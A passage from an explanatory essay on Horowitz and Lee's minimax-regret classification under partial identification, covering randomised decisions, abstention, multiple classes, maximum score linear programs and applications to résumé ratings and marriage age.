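so the two criteria give the same answer exactly when a correct decision costs the same in both states. Horowitz and Lee point out the agreement for the case in which the two mistakes also cost the same, but the mistakes can differ. If both correct decisions cost 1, a missed applicant costs 7 and a wasted interview costs 4, both criteria give 2/3. Equal mistake costs are needed only for both criteria to give a *fair* coin. The 2025 version of the paper assumed exactly that symmetry, which is why its result did not depend on the choice between regret and loss.

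The formula also fits the earlier finding that maximin never leaves a status quo with a known payoff. Suppose the employer's loss from rejecting an applicant is the same whether or not the applicant was good, perhaps because nobody finds out. Then C⁺ = C_b⁻, the numerator is zero, and an employer who follows minimax expected loss never calls an applicant in doubt. The same holds if C⁺ is lower than C_b⁻, which makes the formula negative. If the loss from a correct callback is at least as large as the loss from a wasted one, the employer always calls.

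Minimax regret uses only the difference between the costs of the two decisions in each state, while minimax expected loss also compares costs across states. Cui (2021), in *Individualized Decision-Making Under Partial Identification*, uses the example of a slot machine with two arms to show why this can change a choice. A player who sees only the possible range of the difference between the arms' payoffs might choose one arm, but switch after seeing the range of each arm's payoff, depending on the player's attitude to risk. When the data are good enough to show which arm is better on average, all the criteria in Cui's comparison select that arm. Under partial identification, the criteria can lead to different choices, and Cui concludes that no rule is then optimal by every standard.

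### The same coin for [−0.01, 5] and [−5, 5]

An employer with equal error costs tosses a fair coin for an applicant whose index lies between −5 and 5, and also for one whose index lies between −0.01 and 5. Treating the two alike looks wrong because nearly all of the second interval supports a callback. If the index were a payoff, the minimax-regret probability of a callback for the second applicant would be 5/5.01, or about 0.998.

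Horowitz and Lee's data, which are 2,880 résumé ratings from an experiment by Kessler, Low and Sullivan, contain milder cases. For an applicant with a GPA of 3.2 and no top internship, one of their calculations puts the index between −0.80 and 0.00, after allowing for sampling error. The index rises one for one with GPA, so each extra 0.2 of GPA raises both bounds by 0.2.

| GPA | Interval for the index | Callback probability with equal error costs | Probability if the index were a payoff |
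|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | −0.80 to 0.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 3.4 | −0.60 to 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3.6 | −0.40 to 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3.8 | −0.20 to 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 4.0 | 0.00 to 0.80 | 1 | 1 |

The payoff formula would raise the probability of a callback steadily with GPA, whereas the classification rule holds it at one half from 3.4 to 3.8 and jumps at both ends. The applicant with a GPA of 3.2 is exactly at a jump. If the upper end of this applicant's interval were 0.001 instead of zero, the probability would rise from zero to one half. The 2025 rule would set it at one half even with the upper end at zero.

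Horowitz and Lee tested how sensitive their classifications are by requiring the index to be at least 0.02, and then at least 0.04, away from zero for every group where the data establish its sign. This applicant's interval became −0.78 to −0.02 and then −0.76 to −0.04, and the classification stayed the same. This is only mildly reassuring, because the extra requirement can only narrow an interval, so it could not have moved the upper end above zero, which is the change that would matter here.

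### Why the size of the index may not matter

The reply to the objection is that the index is not measured in units of payoff. Horowitz and Lee's model links it to the data only through its sign. If the index is positive, the probability that an employer is interested is above one half, but the size of the index doesn't determine how far above. The unobserved influences on employers' ratings can follow almost any distribution, and the distribution can differ between types of applicant. An index of 0.01 could therefore go with a probability of 95%, and an index of 5 with a probability of 51%. So the long stretch from 0 to 5 doesn't show that a rejection would be an especially bad mistake. It also doesn't show that a callback is likely to be right, since that would require a probability distribution over the interval.

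This reply depends on the fact that the size of the index isn't linked to how large a loss a mistake causes. The arbitrary scale of the index would not be enough. Horowitz and Lee fix the scale by setting the weight on GPA to one, and they could have chosen another number. But multiplying both ends of an interval by 10 leaves U / (U + |L|) unchanged, so one could still apply the payoff formula.

A critic could also doubt that the loss from a mistake is fixed. Rejecting an applicant who would interest 99% of employers is a far more serious mistake than rejecting one who would interest 51%. Horowitz and Lee describe a loss function that reflects this. It assigns a loss of 1 − τ to rejecting an applicant who turns out to be of interest, and a loss of τ to calling back one who turns out not to be. If the applicant is of interest with probability s, the expected loss is τ(1 − s) from a callback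 and (1 − τ)s from a rejection. The difference is s − τ, so the regret of a wrong decision is the distance between s and τ, which is larger in clear-cut cases.

For a type of applicant who does not appear in the data, the sign of the index shows only which side of τ the probability s is on. If both signs are possible, s could be as high as 1 or as low as 0. The largest possible regret is then 1 − τ for a rejection and τ for a callback, so p* is 1 − τ. When τ is one half, the employer again tosses a fair coin, whether the interval for the index is [−0.01, 5] or [−5, 5].

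The jump at zero has the same explanation. A full-sized mistake becomes possible as soon as the upper end of the interval passes zero, because an index just above zero can belong to an outstanding applicant. In the payoff problem, an upper end of 0.001 adds a possible regret of only 0.001, and p* rises from zero by a correspondingly small amount. The discontinuity therefore arises because the index contains so little information, not because of minimax regret itself.

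### When the size does matter

The reply fails whenever the size of the index limits the loss from a mistake. The clearest example is treatment choice, where the loss from a wrong choice is the size of the treatment's effect. Statisticians often treat this as a classification problem too. Cui describes a method that sorts people into those to treat and those not to treat, and weights each error by the size of the person's expected effect. A fair coin can be a poor choice in such a problem. If a patient's effect lies between −0.01 and 5, the coin risks an expected regret of 2.5, while always treating the patient risks only 0.01.

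Even a planner who particularly dislikes doing harm would rarely have reason to toss a fair coin. Opocher reports that the economist Aleksey Tetenov proposed in 2012 to multiply the regret from adopting an inferior innovation by a weight K, but not the regret from rejecting a better one. With a known interval, the probability of adoption becomes U / (U + K|L|). For the interval from −0.01 to 5, a fair coin requires K = 500, so the planner would have to mind each unit of harm as much as 500 units of missed benefit.

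When payoffs matter and the researcher has only an estimate of the interval, randomising can be unnecessary if the estimated interval lies mostly on one side of zero. In Qiu and Stoye's model of treatment choice, the minimax-regret rule picks one treatment outright for some intervals of this kind, even though they contain zero.

Stronger assumptions can also make the size of the index meaningful. The *logit* model, which Horowitz and Lee use for comparison, specifies the distribution of the unobserved influences, so each value of the index corresponds to one probability. Under this model, an index of −0.01 means that 49.75% of employers would be interested, and an index of 5 means 99.3% would. With τ at one half and losses that depend on the actual outcome, the worst regrets are 0.0025 for a callback and 0.493 for a rejection. This makes p* about 0.995, so an employer who trusts the logit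 model should not toss a fair coin for this applicant.

Many real decisions fall between the case where regret is fixed and the case where it is proportional to the index. The general rule replaces Reg_FN and Reg_FP with the largest regret that each mistake could cause anywhere in the interval. Suppose a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient. Treating a healthy person always causes a regret of 1 from side effects, while failing to treat a sick person causes a regret equal to the index, because sicker patients lose more. The probability of treatment is then c_U / (c_U + 1), which is 5/6 for both [−0.01, 5] and [−5, 5] because only the sign of the lower end matters. As the upper end falls to zero, the probability now falls smoothly to zero. But if the lower end rises to zero while the upper end stays at 5, the probability still jumps from 5/6 to 1, because the fixed regret from treating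 a healthy person disappears all at once.

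## Abstaining, and choosing among more than two options

Horowitz and Lee also consider an employer who can't tell whether an applicant deserves an interview but can *abstain*, for example by asking for more information or putting the applicant on a waiting list. In their other examples, a doctor orders further tests before deciding on treatment, and the Federal Reserve puts off an interest-rate decision until more data arrive.

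Abstaining costs C_∅ whether or not the applicant warrants a callback, and this is more than either correct decision costs. The oracle therefore never abstains, and an employer who does always has some regret. It is C_∅ − C_b⁺ if the applicant warrants a callback and C_∅ − C_b⁻ if not. The larger of the two is

Reg_∅ = C_∅ − min(C_b⁺, C_b⁻).

Under Horowitz and Lee's Theorem 4.1, the employer abstains when the interval for the index strictly contains zero, provided that

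Reg_∅ ≤ min(Reg_FP, Reg_FN).

The proof compares the maximum regret of each option when both signs are possible, which is Reg_FP for a callback, Reg_FN for a rejection and Reg_∅ for abstaining. The condition therefore means that abstaining does at least as well as either decision. If the condition fails, the employer picks the decision with the smaller maximum regret.

If zero is outside the interval or exactly at one end, the employer classifies the applicant as before, however small the loss from abstaining. Of the applicants in the earlier GPA table, only the three with GPAs from 3.4 to 3.8 go on the waiting list.

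A waiting list might lead to a larger loss when the applicant is good, since good applicants may accept another job in the meantime. Horowitz and Lee allow for this by giving abstention a separate loss in each state. Reg_∅ is then the larger of the two resulting regrets, and the rest of the argument is unchanged.

### When the employer can also toss a coin

Theorem 4.1 compares abstaining only with a certain callback and a certain rejection. Horowitz and Lee treat randomising as a separate problem, for employers who can't abstain. An employer who can either abstain or randomise needs a stricter test, which they do not derive but which follows from their loss function.

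Suppose that both correct decisions cost the same, so that abstaining causes a regret of Reg_∅ in both states. If the employer instead randomises between a callback and a rejection with the best probabilities, the expected regret in both states is

Reg_FP × Reg_FN / (Reg_FP + Reg_FN).

The largest expected regret under the best randomisation is always less than the smaller of Reg_FP and Reg_FN. The employer should therefore abstain only if Reg_∅ is below that regret. Abstaining with some probability and randomising otherwise doesn't help, because the largest expected regret is then at best a weighted average of Reg_∅ and the regret from randomising alone.

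For example, suppose a correct decision has a loss of 0, either error has a loss of 10, and abstaining has a loss of 7. The theorem's condition holds because 7 is less than 10, but deciding by a fair coin flip has a maximum expected regret of only 5.

| Cost of abstaining | Best choice without a coin | Best choice with a coin |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Abstain | Abstain |
| 5 | Abstain | Abstain or toss the coin |
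| 7 | Abstain | Toss the coin |
| 12 | Call back or reject | Toss the coin |

A Bayesian employer would have the same limit. If the applicant warrants a callback with probability q, the expected loss is 10q from a rejection and 10(1 − q) from a callback. At least one of these is 5 or less, so abstaining at a loss of 7 would not be worthwhile for any value of q.

Abstaining at a cost of 7 can still make sense. The coin's regret of 5 is only an average, and an employer who wants to rule out a regret of 10, or who is not allowed to decide applications by lot, can reasonably use Horowitz and Lee's condition.

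As with payoffs, tossing the coin matters most when the two errors are equally bad, because it then halves the maximum the employer should pay to abstain.

The same test applies to treatments, with U and |L| in place of the two regrets. In the trial with missing patients, where the contrast lies between −7 and 13 recoveries per 100, a planner should postpone the choice only if the delay loses fewer than 4.55 recoveries per 100. If the contrast lies between −0.01 and 5, the limit is about 0.01, so almost no delay is worthwhile. For an employer with fixed error costs, the limit is the same for every interval that strictly contains zero.

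If the two correct decisions have different costs, the best rule may combine abstaining with one of the decisions. In the earlier example, a correct callback costs 0, a correct rejection 2, a missed applicant 6 and a wasted interview 5. Suppose that abstaining costs 3, which gives a regret of 3 if the applicant warrants a callback and 1 if not. The theorem's condition just holds, since Reg_∅ and Reg_FP are both 3. Randomising between a callback and a rejection reduces the largest expected regret to 2. But the employer can reduce it to 1.8, the lowest possible, by abstaining with probability 0.6 and calling back with probability 0.4. The expected regret is then 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 if the applicant warrants a callback, and 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8 if not.

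### What abstaining costs

The loss from abstaining must include the expected loss from the decision that follows. Suppose a doctor abstains by ordering a test, then acts on its result. Testing adds a loss of 1, an error adds 10, and the test is wrong with probability e whatever the patient's condition. The expected loss from abstaining is therefore 1 + 10e. If the test is wrong 10% of the time, this is 2, so the test is worth ordering. If it is wrong 45% of the time, this is 5.5, which is worse than the expected loss of 5 from tossing a coin.

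Even an accurate test may not improve patients' health. CeMMAP's *Social Planning under Uncertainty* (2023), a set of lectures by Manski, discusses a tuberculosis test called Xpert. Trials showed that it was faster and more accurate than smear microscopy, the most common test, but later trials found no effect on illness or deaths. Rachel Cassidy and Manski modelled how a clinician might choose between treating a patient immediately, not treating, and ordering a test, when the test's accuracy or the disease's prevalence is only partly known. In the example above, a doctor who knew only that e was between 5% and 45% would use the upper figure under minimax regret and would not order the test.

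Machine-learning researchers study a similar problem called *selective classification*, or classification with a reject option, in which a classifier may decline to classify some cases. Horowitz and Lee point out that this literature usually takes the loss function as given, whereas they tie theirs to a particular model and its identified interval. An employer who abstains needs a different kind of information, such as a reference or a work sample, because more résumé ratings of the same kind can't narrow the identified interval.

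Breza, Chandrasekhar and Viviano (2025), in *Evidence aggregation with ignorance in mind*, link the loss from abstaining to the size of a follow-up study. In their setting, a researcher wants to summarise how a policy's effect varies across many types of people and places, using a simple model such as a few groups with one predicted effect each. For each type, the researcher either makes a prediction and incurs its squared error as a loss, or abstains and incurs a fixed loss. The types for which the researcher abstains form the "basin of ignorance".

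A researcher can set the loss from abstaining equal to the mean squared error that would remain after a follow-up experiment. If the follow-up would give an unbiased estimate with a standard error of 0.1, that loss is 0.01. A researcher who knew the true effects would then abstain wherever the simple model was off by more than 0.1. Because the true effects are unknown, Breza and colleagues compare each prediction with a noisy estimate and subtract the squared error they would expect from sampling alone.

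The researchers applied the method to an anti-poverty programme tested in six countries. The method set aside about 15% of the observations, and several of the remaining groups included people from more than one country. When the researchers required a prediction for everyone, the method mainly split people by country and produced several small groups with extreme predictions.

This reason for abstaining differs from Horowitz and Lee's. Breza and colleagues average the loss over types instead of guarding against the worst state, and they abstain where a simple summary fits badly. A type could therefore end up in the basin of ignorance because it is unlike the others, even if its effect is known precisely and there is no doubt about whether the policy helps.

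### More than two classes

Horowitz and Lee consider two classes, but the same reasoning extends to more. Suppose the data leave m classes possible, exactly one of which is right. A correct classification has zero loss, and missing class j has loss c_j whichever wrong class the rule picks. If the rule picks class j with probability p_j, its expected regret when j is right is (1 − p_j)c_j.

If every error carries the same loss c, the minimax-regret rule chooses each of the m possible classes with probability 1/m. Any other rule gives some class a lower probability, and so has a higher expected regret when that class is right. The largest expected regret under equal probabilities is c(1 − 1/m), which rises with the number of classes. If c is 10, this regret is 5 with two classes, 6.67 with three and 7.50 with four. A decision-maker whose loss from abstaining is 7 should therefore randomise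 between two or three classes, but abstain if four or more are possible.

Suppose now that the costs differ, and let v be the largest expected regret that the decision-maker will accept. To keep (1 − p_j)c_j at or below v, p_j must be at least 1 − v/c_j. A lower v requires higher probabilities, so the best v is the one at which these minimum probabilities add up to one. The rule is

p_j = 1 − v/c_j,

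with p_j set to zero for any class that costs v or less to miss. If k classes have positive probabilities, v is k − 1 divided by the sum of 1/c_j over those classes. With two classes this gives the earlier formula.

If three classes have costs of 6, 3 and 1, including all of them would give v = 2/(1/6 + 1/3 + 1) = 1.33, but the third class would then have a negative probability. Leaving it out gives v = 1/(1/6 + 1/3) = 2.

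| Cost of missing the class | Probability | Expected regret if the class is right |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2/3 | 2 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

The rule never picks the third class, even though it may be the right one and nothing suggests it is unlikely. Missing it every time causes a regret of 1, which is less than the 2 that the decision-maker already risks on the other classes. If missing it caused a regret of 3 instead, the rule would pick the three classes with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.

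The equal probabilities depend on how the decision-maker defines the classes. A doctor who considers both errors equally bad might toss a fair coin between "healthy" and "infected". If the doctor divides "infected" into "viral" and "bacterial", each of the three classes gets 1/3, and the probability of diagnosing an infection rises from 1/2 to 2/3. This equal split is right only if mistaking a viral infection for a bacterial one is as bad as missing an infection. If the distinction makes no difference to the patient, the two should count as one class.

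Some errors are also worse than others for the same true class. For example, if a tumour could be grade 1, 2 or 3, the regret might be 1 for being one grade out and 4 for being two grades out. Choosing each grade with equal probability then gives an expected regret of 5/3 when the true grade is 1 or 3. Always choosing grade 2 gives a regret of at most 1. No randomised rule can improve on that, because if grades 1 and 3 were equally likely, choosing either would have an expected regret of 2, compared with 1 for choosing grade 2. So a minimax-regret rule doesn't always randomise when there are more than two options.

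### Many treatments with missing outcomes

With two treatments and missing outcomes, Manski's minimax-regret planner gives each treatment to some people unless one dominates the other. In *Minimax Regret Treatment Choice with Incomplete Data and Many Treatments*, Stoye (2006) extended Manski's analysis to any finite number of treatments and found that with three or more undominated treatments, the rule may assign everyone to the same one.

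Suppose the status quo cures 60 patients in every 100, and an untested drug, A, could cure anywhere from 0 to 100. The two-treatment rule gives A to 40% of patients. Now suppose there is a second untested drug, B, with the same range. Each of the three treatments is best in some state, so none is dominated. The table gives the regret, in cures per 100 patients, in the states that matter.

| Allocation | A cures all, B none | B cures all, A none | Neither cures anyone |
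|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone on the status quo | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 20% on A, 20% on B, the rest on the status quo | 44 | 44 | 24 |
| 40% on A, the rest on the status quo | 24 | 64 | 24 |

The best allocation keeps everyone on the status quo. Moving one patient from the status quo to A reduces regret by 0.4 cures if A is the drug that works, but raises it by 0.6 if B is. Moving a patient to B has the same effects with the drugs reversed, so using either drug raises the average regret over those two states above 40. Adding B therefore reduces A's share from 40% to zero, even though nobody receives B. Critics of minimax regret object to this kind of dependence on which options are available.

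The allocation changes abruptly when the status quo's cure rate crosses 50%. If the rate is above 50%, everyone stays on the status quo. If it is below 50%, half the patients get A and half get B. With only one untested drug, by contrast, the share of patients who get it falls gradually as the status quo's cure rate rises.

Other work on many treatments deals with sampling error when the payoffs are identified. Masten (2023), in *Minimax-regret treatment rules with many treatments*, proved that giving everyone the treatment with the highest estimated payoff is minimax-regret optimal in large samples when the treatment groups are about equal in size. *A Note on Minimax Regret Rules with Multiple Treatments in Finite Samples* extends a known two-treatment rule to any finite number of treatments in finite samples with matched treatment assignment.

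## Computing the interval for a classification from data

To apply the classification rule, an employer must know whether the interval for an applicant's index lies above zero, lies below zero or contains it. Horowitz and Lee compute this interval from data on other applicants, using the *maximum score model* that Manski introduced in 1975.

### The maximum score model

Let Y be 1 if an employer is interested in an applicant and 0 if not, and let X be the list of features on the résumé. In the model,

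Y = 1 when β′X − U > 0,

where β′X is the index, a sum of the features multiplied by unknown weights β, and U is everything else that affects the employer's interest. The main assumption about U is that it falls below zero with probability τ, whatever the features are. At an index of zero the probability of interest is therefore τ, and a higher index can only raise it. So if no group of applicants has a probability of exactly τ, the probability is above τ when the index is positive and below τ when it is negative.

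The model assumes little else about U, but it does assume that the features combine into a weighted sum.

Horowitz and Lee fix the scale by setting the first weight to 1. This also assumes that the first feature raises the index, which seems safe for GPA.

Manski's original estimator selects a single best set of weights. When τ is one half, these are the weights that classify the most outcomes in the sample correctly. Finding them is a hard combinatorial problem, and studies that use modern solvers have typically kept to samples of around 1,000 observations. Even when the data can determine the weights uniquely, the estimation error shrinks only with the cube root of the sample size, so halving it takes eight times as much data instead of the usual four.

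### What the signs reveal about the weights

If the features take only a few values, even unlimited data generally won't determine the weights exactly. For each combination of feature values in the data, a large sample shows whether the probability of interest is above or below τ, and therefore whether the index is positive or negative. The probability's distance from τ doesn't narrow down the weights any further, because the distribution of U is unknown. Each combination thus contributes one inequality, and any weights that satisfy all the inequalities fit the data.

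Suppose the index is x₁ + b x₂, where b is an unknown weight between −5 and 5. The data show a positive sign at two points:

- At (1, 1), 1 + b is positive, so b is at least −1.
- At (1, −2), 1 − 2b is positive, so b is at most 0.5.

The identified interval for b is [−1, 0.5]. Strictly, b can't equal either limit, but including the limits simplifies the calculation and doesn't narrow the interval. This range for b gives the following intervals for three new cases.

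| New case | Index | Interval for the index | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2 + b | 1 to 2.5 | Class 1 |
| (−1, 1) | −1 + b | −2 to −0.5 | Class 0 |
| (1, 3) | 1 + 3b | −2 to 2.5 | Randomise |

The data are enough to classify two of the three cases, even though the researcher can't tell whether x₂ raises or lowers the index. The third remains unresolved because its x₂ is larger, so its index depends much more on b. None of the three appears in the data, so the researcher could not have classified them by looking up the outcomes of identical cases.

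### Two linear programs

With more than one unknown weight, the limits are harder to find by hand. Let x_j be the features of the j-th observed group, and let d_j be 1 if its probability of interest is above τ and −1 if it is below. For a new case with features r, the ends of the interval are

c_U = the largest value of b′r, and c_L = the smallest value of b′r,

over all weights b that have a first weight of 1, keep the other weights within their allowed ranges, and satisfy

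d_j b′x_j ≥ 0 for every observed group j.

The quantity to optimise and the constraints are both linear in b, so each end of the interval can be found by solving a *linear program*, which standard software does quickly even for large problems. Horowitz and Lee can therefore avoid the hard search for the best-scoring weights. They need only the extreme values of one sum and never choose a single set of weights.

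The inequalities leave out some information. If exactly half the employers were interested at (1, 1) and τ were one half, the index there would be zero, and b would have to be −1. The case (1, 3) would then have an index of −2 and belong to class 0. *Random Set Quantile Estimation of Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026) points out that maximum score discards such equalities, which can occur when features are discrete. Khan, Komarova and Nekipelov (2023), in *Sharp and Robust Estimation of Partially Identified Discrete Response Models*, likewise find that with discrete features the estimator is robust but not always *sharp*, meaning the set of weights it gives can be larger than necessary.

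Horowitz and Lee assume that no observed group has a probability of exactly τ. Such an equality would be hard to detect in a sample anyway, because the share of interested employers would rarely be exactly one half even if the true probability were. A researcher would have to decide how close to τ counts as equal, and there is no obvious way to do so. Horowitz and Lee also cite results by Rosen and Ura suggesting that exact equalities add little to what can be learned about the weights from a finite sample.

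### Allowing for sampling error

In a sample, the share of interested employers in a group might be above τ when the true probability is below it. Horowitz and Lee therefore put a confidence interval around each group's estimated distance from τ. They split the 5% allowance for error equally among the groups, so that the intervals cover all the true distances at once with at least 95% probability.

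If a group's interval lies entirely above or below zero, the linear programs include its sign as a constraint. If the interval contains zero, they omit that constraint. Suppose there are 12 groups, τ is one half, and one group contains 226 ratings. With a normal approximation, this group's sign is a constraint only if more than about 59% or less than about 41% of the ratings show interest. Horowitz and Lee also give a version based on Hoeffding's inequality, which is valid for samples of any size. With that version, the share must be above about 62% or below about 38%.

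Dropping a constraint lets in more weights, so it can widen the interval for a new case but never narrow it. If every remaining constraint has the right sign, the estimated interval contains the population interval. Horowitz and Lee prove that this happens with probability at least 95% (approximately, in the version that uses the normal approximation).

Their *plug-in* rule then treats the estimated interval as if it were the true one. It assigns class 1 or class 0 if the interval lies on one side of zero, and randomises if zero is strictly inside. Their optimality theorems assume a known interval, so they do not establish that plugging in an estimate is minimax-regret optimal.

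A smaller sample leads to wider confidence intervals, fewer constraints and more coin tosses. In the earlier example, if the sample were too small to establish the sign at (1, −2), the weight b could be anything from −1 to 5. The interval for (−1, 1) would widen from [−2, −0.5] to [−2, 4], so this case would change from class 0 to a coin toss. The interval for (2, 1) would become [1, 7], so that case would stay in class 1. If the sign at (1, 1) were uncertain instead, (2, 1) would change to a coin toss and (−1, 1) would stay in class 0.

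### What the error bounds guarantee

Horowitz and Lee count a misclassification when the plug-in rule and the population rule disagree. The population rule uses the exact interval and also decides by coin toss when that interval contains zero. Their bounds therefore limit the effect of sampling error, not the number of applicants the employer judges wrongly.

If every constraint has the right sign, the plug-in rule can err only by being too cautious. A case that the population rule would randomise also has zero inside its wider estimated interval, so the plug-in rule randomises it too. The only possible disagreement is a needless coin toss, where the population rule would have settled on a class. (The comparison assumes that both rules use the same toss. Two separate fair coins would disagree half the time even if the intervals were identical.)

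Keeping a constraint with the wrong sign is more serious but rare. With the Hoeffding version at the 95% level, the probability of this error is at most 2.5%, and the bound falls quickly as the true probabilities move away from τ.

The bound on regret combines the two kinds of error. With the best probabilities of randomising, the expected excess regret over the population rule is at most

(larger of Reg_FP and Reg_FN) × P(a wrong sign) + [Reg_FP × Reg_FN / (Reg_FP + Reg_FN)] × P(a needless toss).

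The expression in square brackets is the expected regret of the randomised decision. If both errors cause a regret of 10, a 1% chance of a wrong sign and a 30% chance of a needless toss limit the excess regret to 0.1 + 1.5 = 1.6. The bound includes only increases in regret, although a wrong sign can occasionally reduce regret by making the plug-in rule choose the right class for a case that the population rule would randomise.

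A needless toss happens only if particular constraints are lost. For (2, 1) the only one that matters is the sign at (1, 1), so a shortage of data at (1, −2) does no harm. The bound on the probability of losing a constraint depends on the size of the group and on how far its true probability is from τ. Suppose there are 12 groups, τ is one half, and the true probability in the group is 60%. With 226 ratings the Hoeffding bound is 100%, which is uninformative. With 1,000 ratings it is about 2%. If the true probability is 51%, the bound stays at 100% until the group has more than about 30,000 ratings.

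### Résumé ratings

In *Incentivized Resume Rating* (Kessler, Low and Sullivan, 2019), employers recruiting seniors from a prestigious college rated their interest in hiring the candidate on each résumé from 1 to 10. They knew the résumés were hypothetical, but had a reason to answer honestly because the researchers used the ratings to match them with real job seekers.

Horowitz and Lee count a rating of 5 or more as interest and set τ at one half. They sort the 2,880 ratings into 12 groups by six levels of GPA and whether the candidate had a top internship. Each group contains between 110 and 347 ratings. After allowing for sampling error, they find that a top internship is worth between −0.20 and 1.00 GPA points, and that the constant in the index is between −4.00 and −3.40. The constraints behind these limits imply the intervals below. If both errors are equally bad, the minimax-regret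 rule is to classify the doubtful groups by tossing a fair coin.

| GPA | Index without a top internship | Decision | Index with one | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | −1.0 to −0.4 | Class 0 | −0.6 to 0 | Class 0 |
| 3.2 | −0.8 to −0.2 | Class 0 | −0.4 to 0.2 | Coin |
| 3.4 | −0.6 to 0 | Class 0 | −0.2 to 0.4 | Coin |
| 3.6 | −0.4 to 0.2 | Coin | 0 to 0.6 | Class 1 |
| 3.8 | −0.2 to 0.4 | Coin | 0.2 to 0.8 | Class 1 |
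| 4.0 | 0 to 0.6 | Class 1 | 0.4 to 1.0 | Class 1 |

Four of the 12 groups have zero strictly inside their interval. The data don't establish that the internship helps, since its weight could be slightly negative, but they still determine how to classify the other eight groups.

Two other calculations classify all 12 groups. If the researcher treats the sample shares as exact, the internship is worth between 0.20 and 0.60 GPA points, and it changes the decision at GPAs of 3.2 and 3.4. The logit model gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.32 to 0.58 for this value, and the internship changes the decision at 3.4 and 3.6. The two methods disagree about a GPA of 3.2 with the internship and a GPA of 3.6 without it, and both groups are among the four that the more cautious rule decides by coin toss. An employer who used only the logit model would not have seen that the decisions for these two groups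 were in doubt.

Rounding GPA into six levels makes the data look more precise than they are. The group labelled 3.6, for example, contains GPAs from 3.4 to 3.6. If most employers are interested in this group, and a higher GPA never reduces their interest, the index must be positive at 3.6 but could still be negative at 3.4. Similarly, a negative sign for the group shows only that the index is negative at 3.4. When Horowitz and Lee weaken the constraints in this way, the number of doubtful groups rises from four to six. The earlier table of callback probabilities has wider intervals because it came from this calculation.

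### Age at marriage

The second application uses a much larger dataset. Corno, Hildebrandt and Voena (2020), in *Age of Marriage, Weather Shocks, and the Direction of Marriage Payments*, studied how economic conditions affect when women marry. In sub-Saharan Africa, the bride's family often receives a payment, called a bride price, so a family that loses income in a drought may have a reason to marry off a daughter earlier.

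Horowitz and Lee use their African sample, which has more than two million observations. Each observation records whether a woman married at a given age. The features are age (12 to 24), whether there was a drought, and birth cohort (one of four), giving 104 combinations. Marriage rates rise roughly linearly until about 18 and then level off, so age enters the index only up to 18.

Horowitz and Lee set τ at 0.12. Class 1 therefore means only that the probability of marrying at that age is above 12%, which doesn't make marriage likely. When the decision doesn't determine τ, they suggest using the share of the sample with Y = 1 as a simple benchmark.

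After allowing for sampling error, their rule leaves 12 of the 104 combinations (about 12%) in doubt, compared with a third of the résumé groups. Some doubt remains even with two million observations, partly because women in the same area may have similar outcomes. The researchers therefore treat areas, not individual women, as independent when they calculate the confidence intervals.

The logit model puts 70 combinations in class 1 and 34 in class 0. It differs in only four combinations from the maximum score rule that treats sample shares as exact. The logit probabilities for those four are between 0.100 and 0.123, close to the cutoff. Under both methods, women born later reach class 1 at older ages.

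The close agreement is reassuring about the logit model, but it doesn't show which method is more accurate. All 12 résumé groups and all 104 marriage combinations appear in the data, so these results are more informative about sampling error than about how well either model predicts cases absent from the data. For such a case, a researcher who relies only on each group's own outcomes has no data to use. Logit would always give an answer, and so would a *support vector machine*, a common machine-learning classifier. But with a support vector machine, many different boundaries usually fit the signs in discrete data equally well, and choosing one hides the fact that others would classify some cases differently.

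### Simulations

Horowitz and Lee also generated artificial ratings for the résumés in the experiment, using a known index of GPA + 0.4 × internship − 3.7. In one design, the random part of the ratings has the same spread for every résumé, while in the other, the spread increases with GPA and is larger for résumés with an internship. The true weight on the internship is 0.4, but even unlimited data would only narrow the possible values to [0.2, 0.6]. The table shows the average estimated interval over 1,000 simulated samples.

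| Ratings | Normal approximation, equal spread | Normal approximation, unequal spread | Hoeffding, equal spread | Hoeffding, unequal spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,880 | −0.03 to 0.92 | −0.19 to 6.25 | −0.13 to 1.71 | −0.33 to 8.55 |
| 8,640 | 0.18 to 0.63 | 0.03 to 1.16 | 0.13 to 0.68 | −0.02 to 2.40 |
| 28,800 | 0.20 to 0.60 | 0.15 to 0.65 | 0.20 to 0.60 | 0.10 to 0.71 |
| 86,400 | 0.20 to 0.60 | 0.20 to 0.60 | 0.20 to 0.60 | 0.20 to 0.60 |

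The estimated interval contained the whole of [0.2, 0.6] in every simulated sample, although the method guarantees this only 95% of the time. The method is therefore more conservative than necessary, at least in these designs. The average upper ends at 2,880 ratings are very high because some samples lose every constraint that would limit the weight from above. The only limit left is then the maximum of 10 that Horowitz and Lee set in advance, so the average partly reflects their choice of range. The Hoeffding version is so wide at this sample size that they leave it out of the résumé application.

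The 2025 version of the paper used the same simulated index to compare two classifiers on the 12 groups. One was the plug-in rule with a fair coin, and the other used only whether more than half of a group's own ratings showed interest. The table gives the average share of groups for which each classifier's result differed from the population rule's.

| Ratings | Plug-in rule, equal spread | Plug-in rule, unequal spread | Group's own ratings, equal spread | Group's own ratings, unequal spread |
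|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,880 | 2.7% | 8.1% | 12.7% | 13.0% |
| 5,760 | 0.8% | 2.1% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 8,640 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 12.3% | 12.5% |

This comparison is unfair to the second classifier, although Horowitz and Lee took it as evidence that the model is valuable even when there are data on every group. In the simulated population, the intervals for four groups have one end at exactly zero. For example, the index for a GPA of 3.6 without an internship lies between −0.2 and 0. Under the 2025 rule, the population classifier tossed a coin for such a group, even though enough ratings would show that the group's index is negative. A classifier that gets the sign right will disagree with the coin half the time, which is enough to explain why the second classifier's disagreement rate stays near 12% however many ratings there are.

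The 2026 revision instead tests a kind of résumé that is missing from the data, such as one with a GPA of 3.9 and no top internship. This is a better test of the model because there are no ratings of identical résumés to rely on. In the simulated population, this résumé's index lies between 0.1 and 0.3, so it belongs in class 1. The plug-in rule can establish this only if it keeps the constraint from the group with a GPA of 3.8, in which about 58% of employers are interested under the equal-spread design. If that group had 226 ratings, the rule would keep the constraint only about a third of the time and would otherwise toss a coin. With three times as many ratings, it would keep it about 90% of the time.

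### If the model is wrong

Horowitz and Lee acknowledge that the maximum score model can be misspecified and that this may cause misclassification. Their error bounds do not account for this, because the population rule they use as a benchmark relies on the same model.

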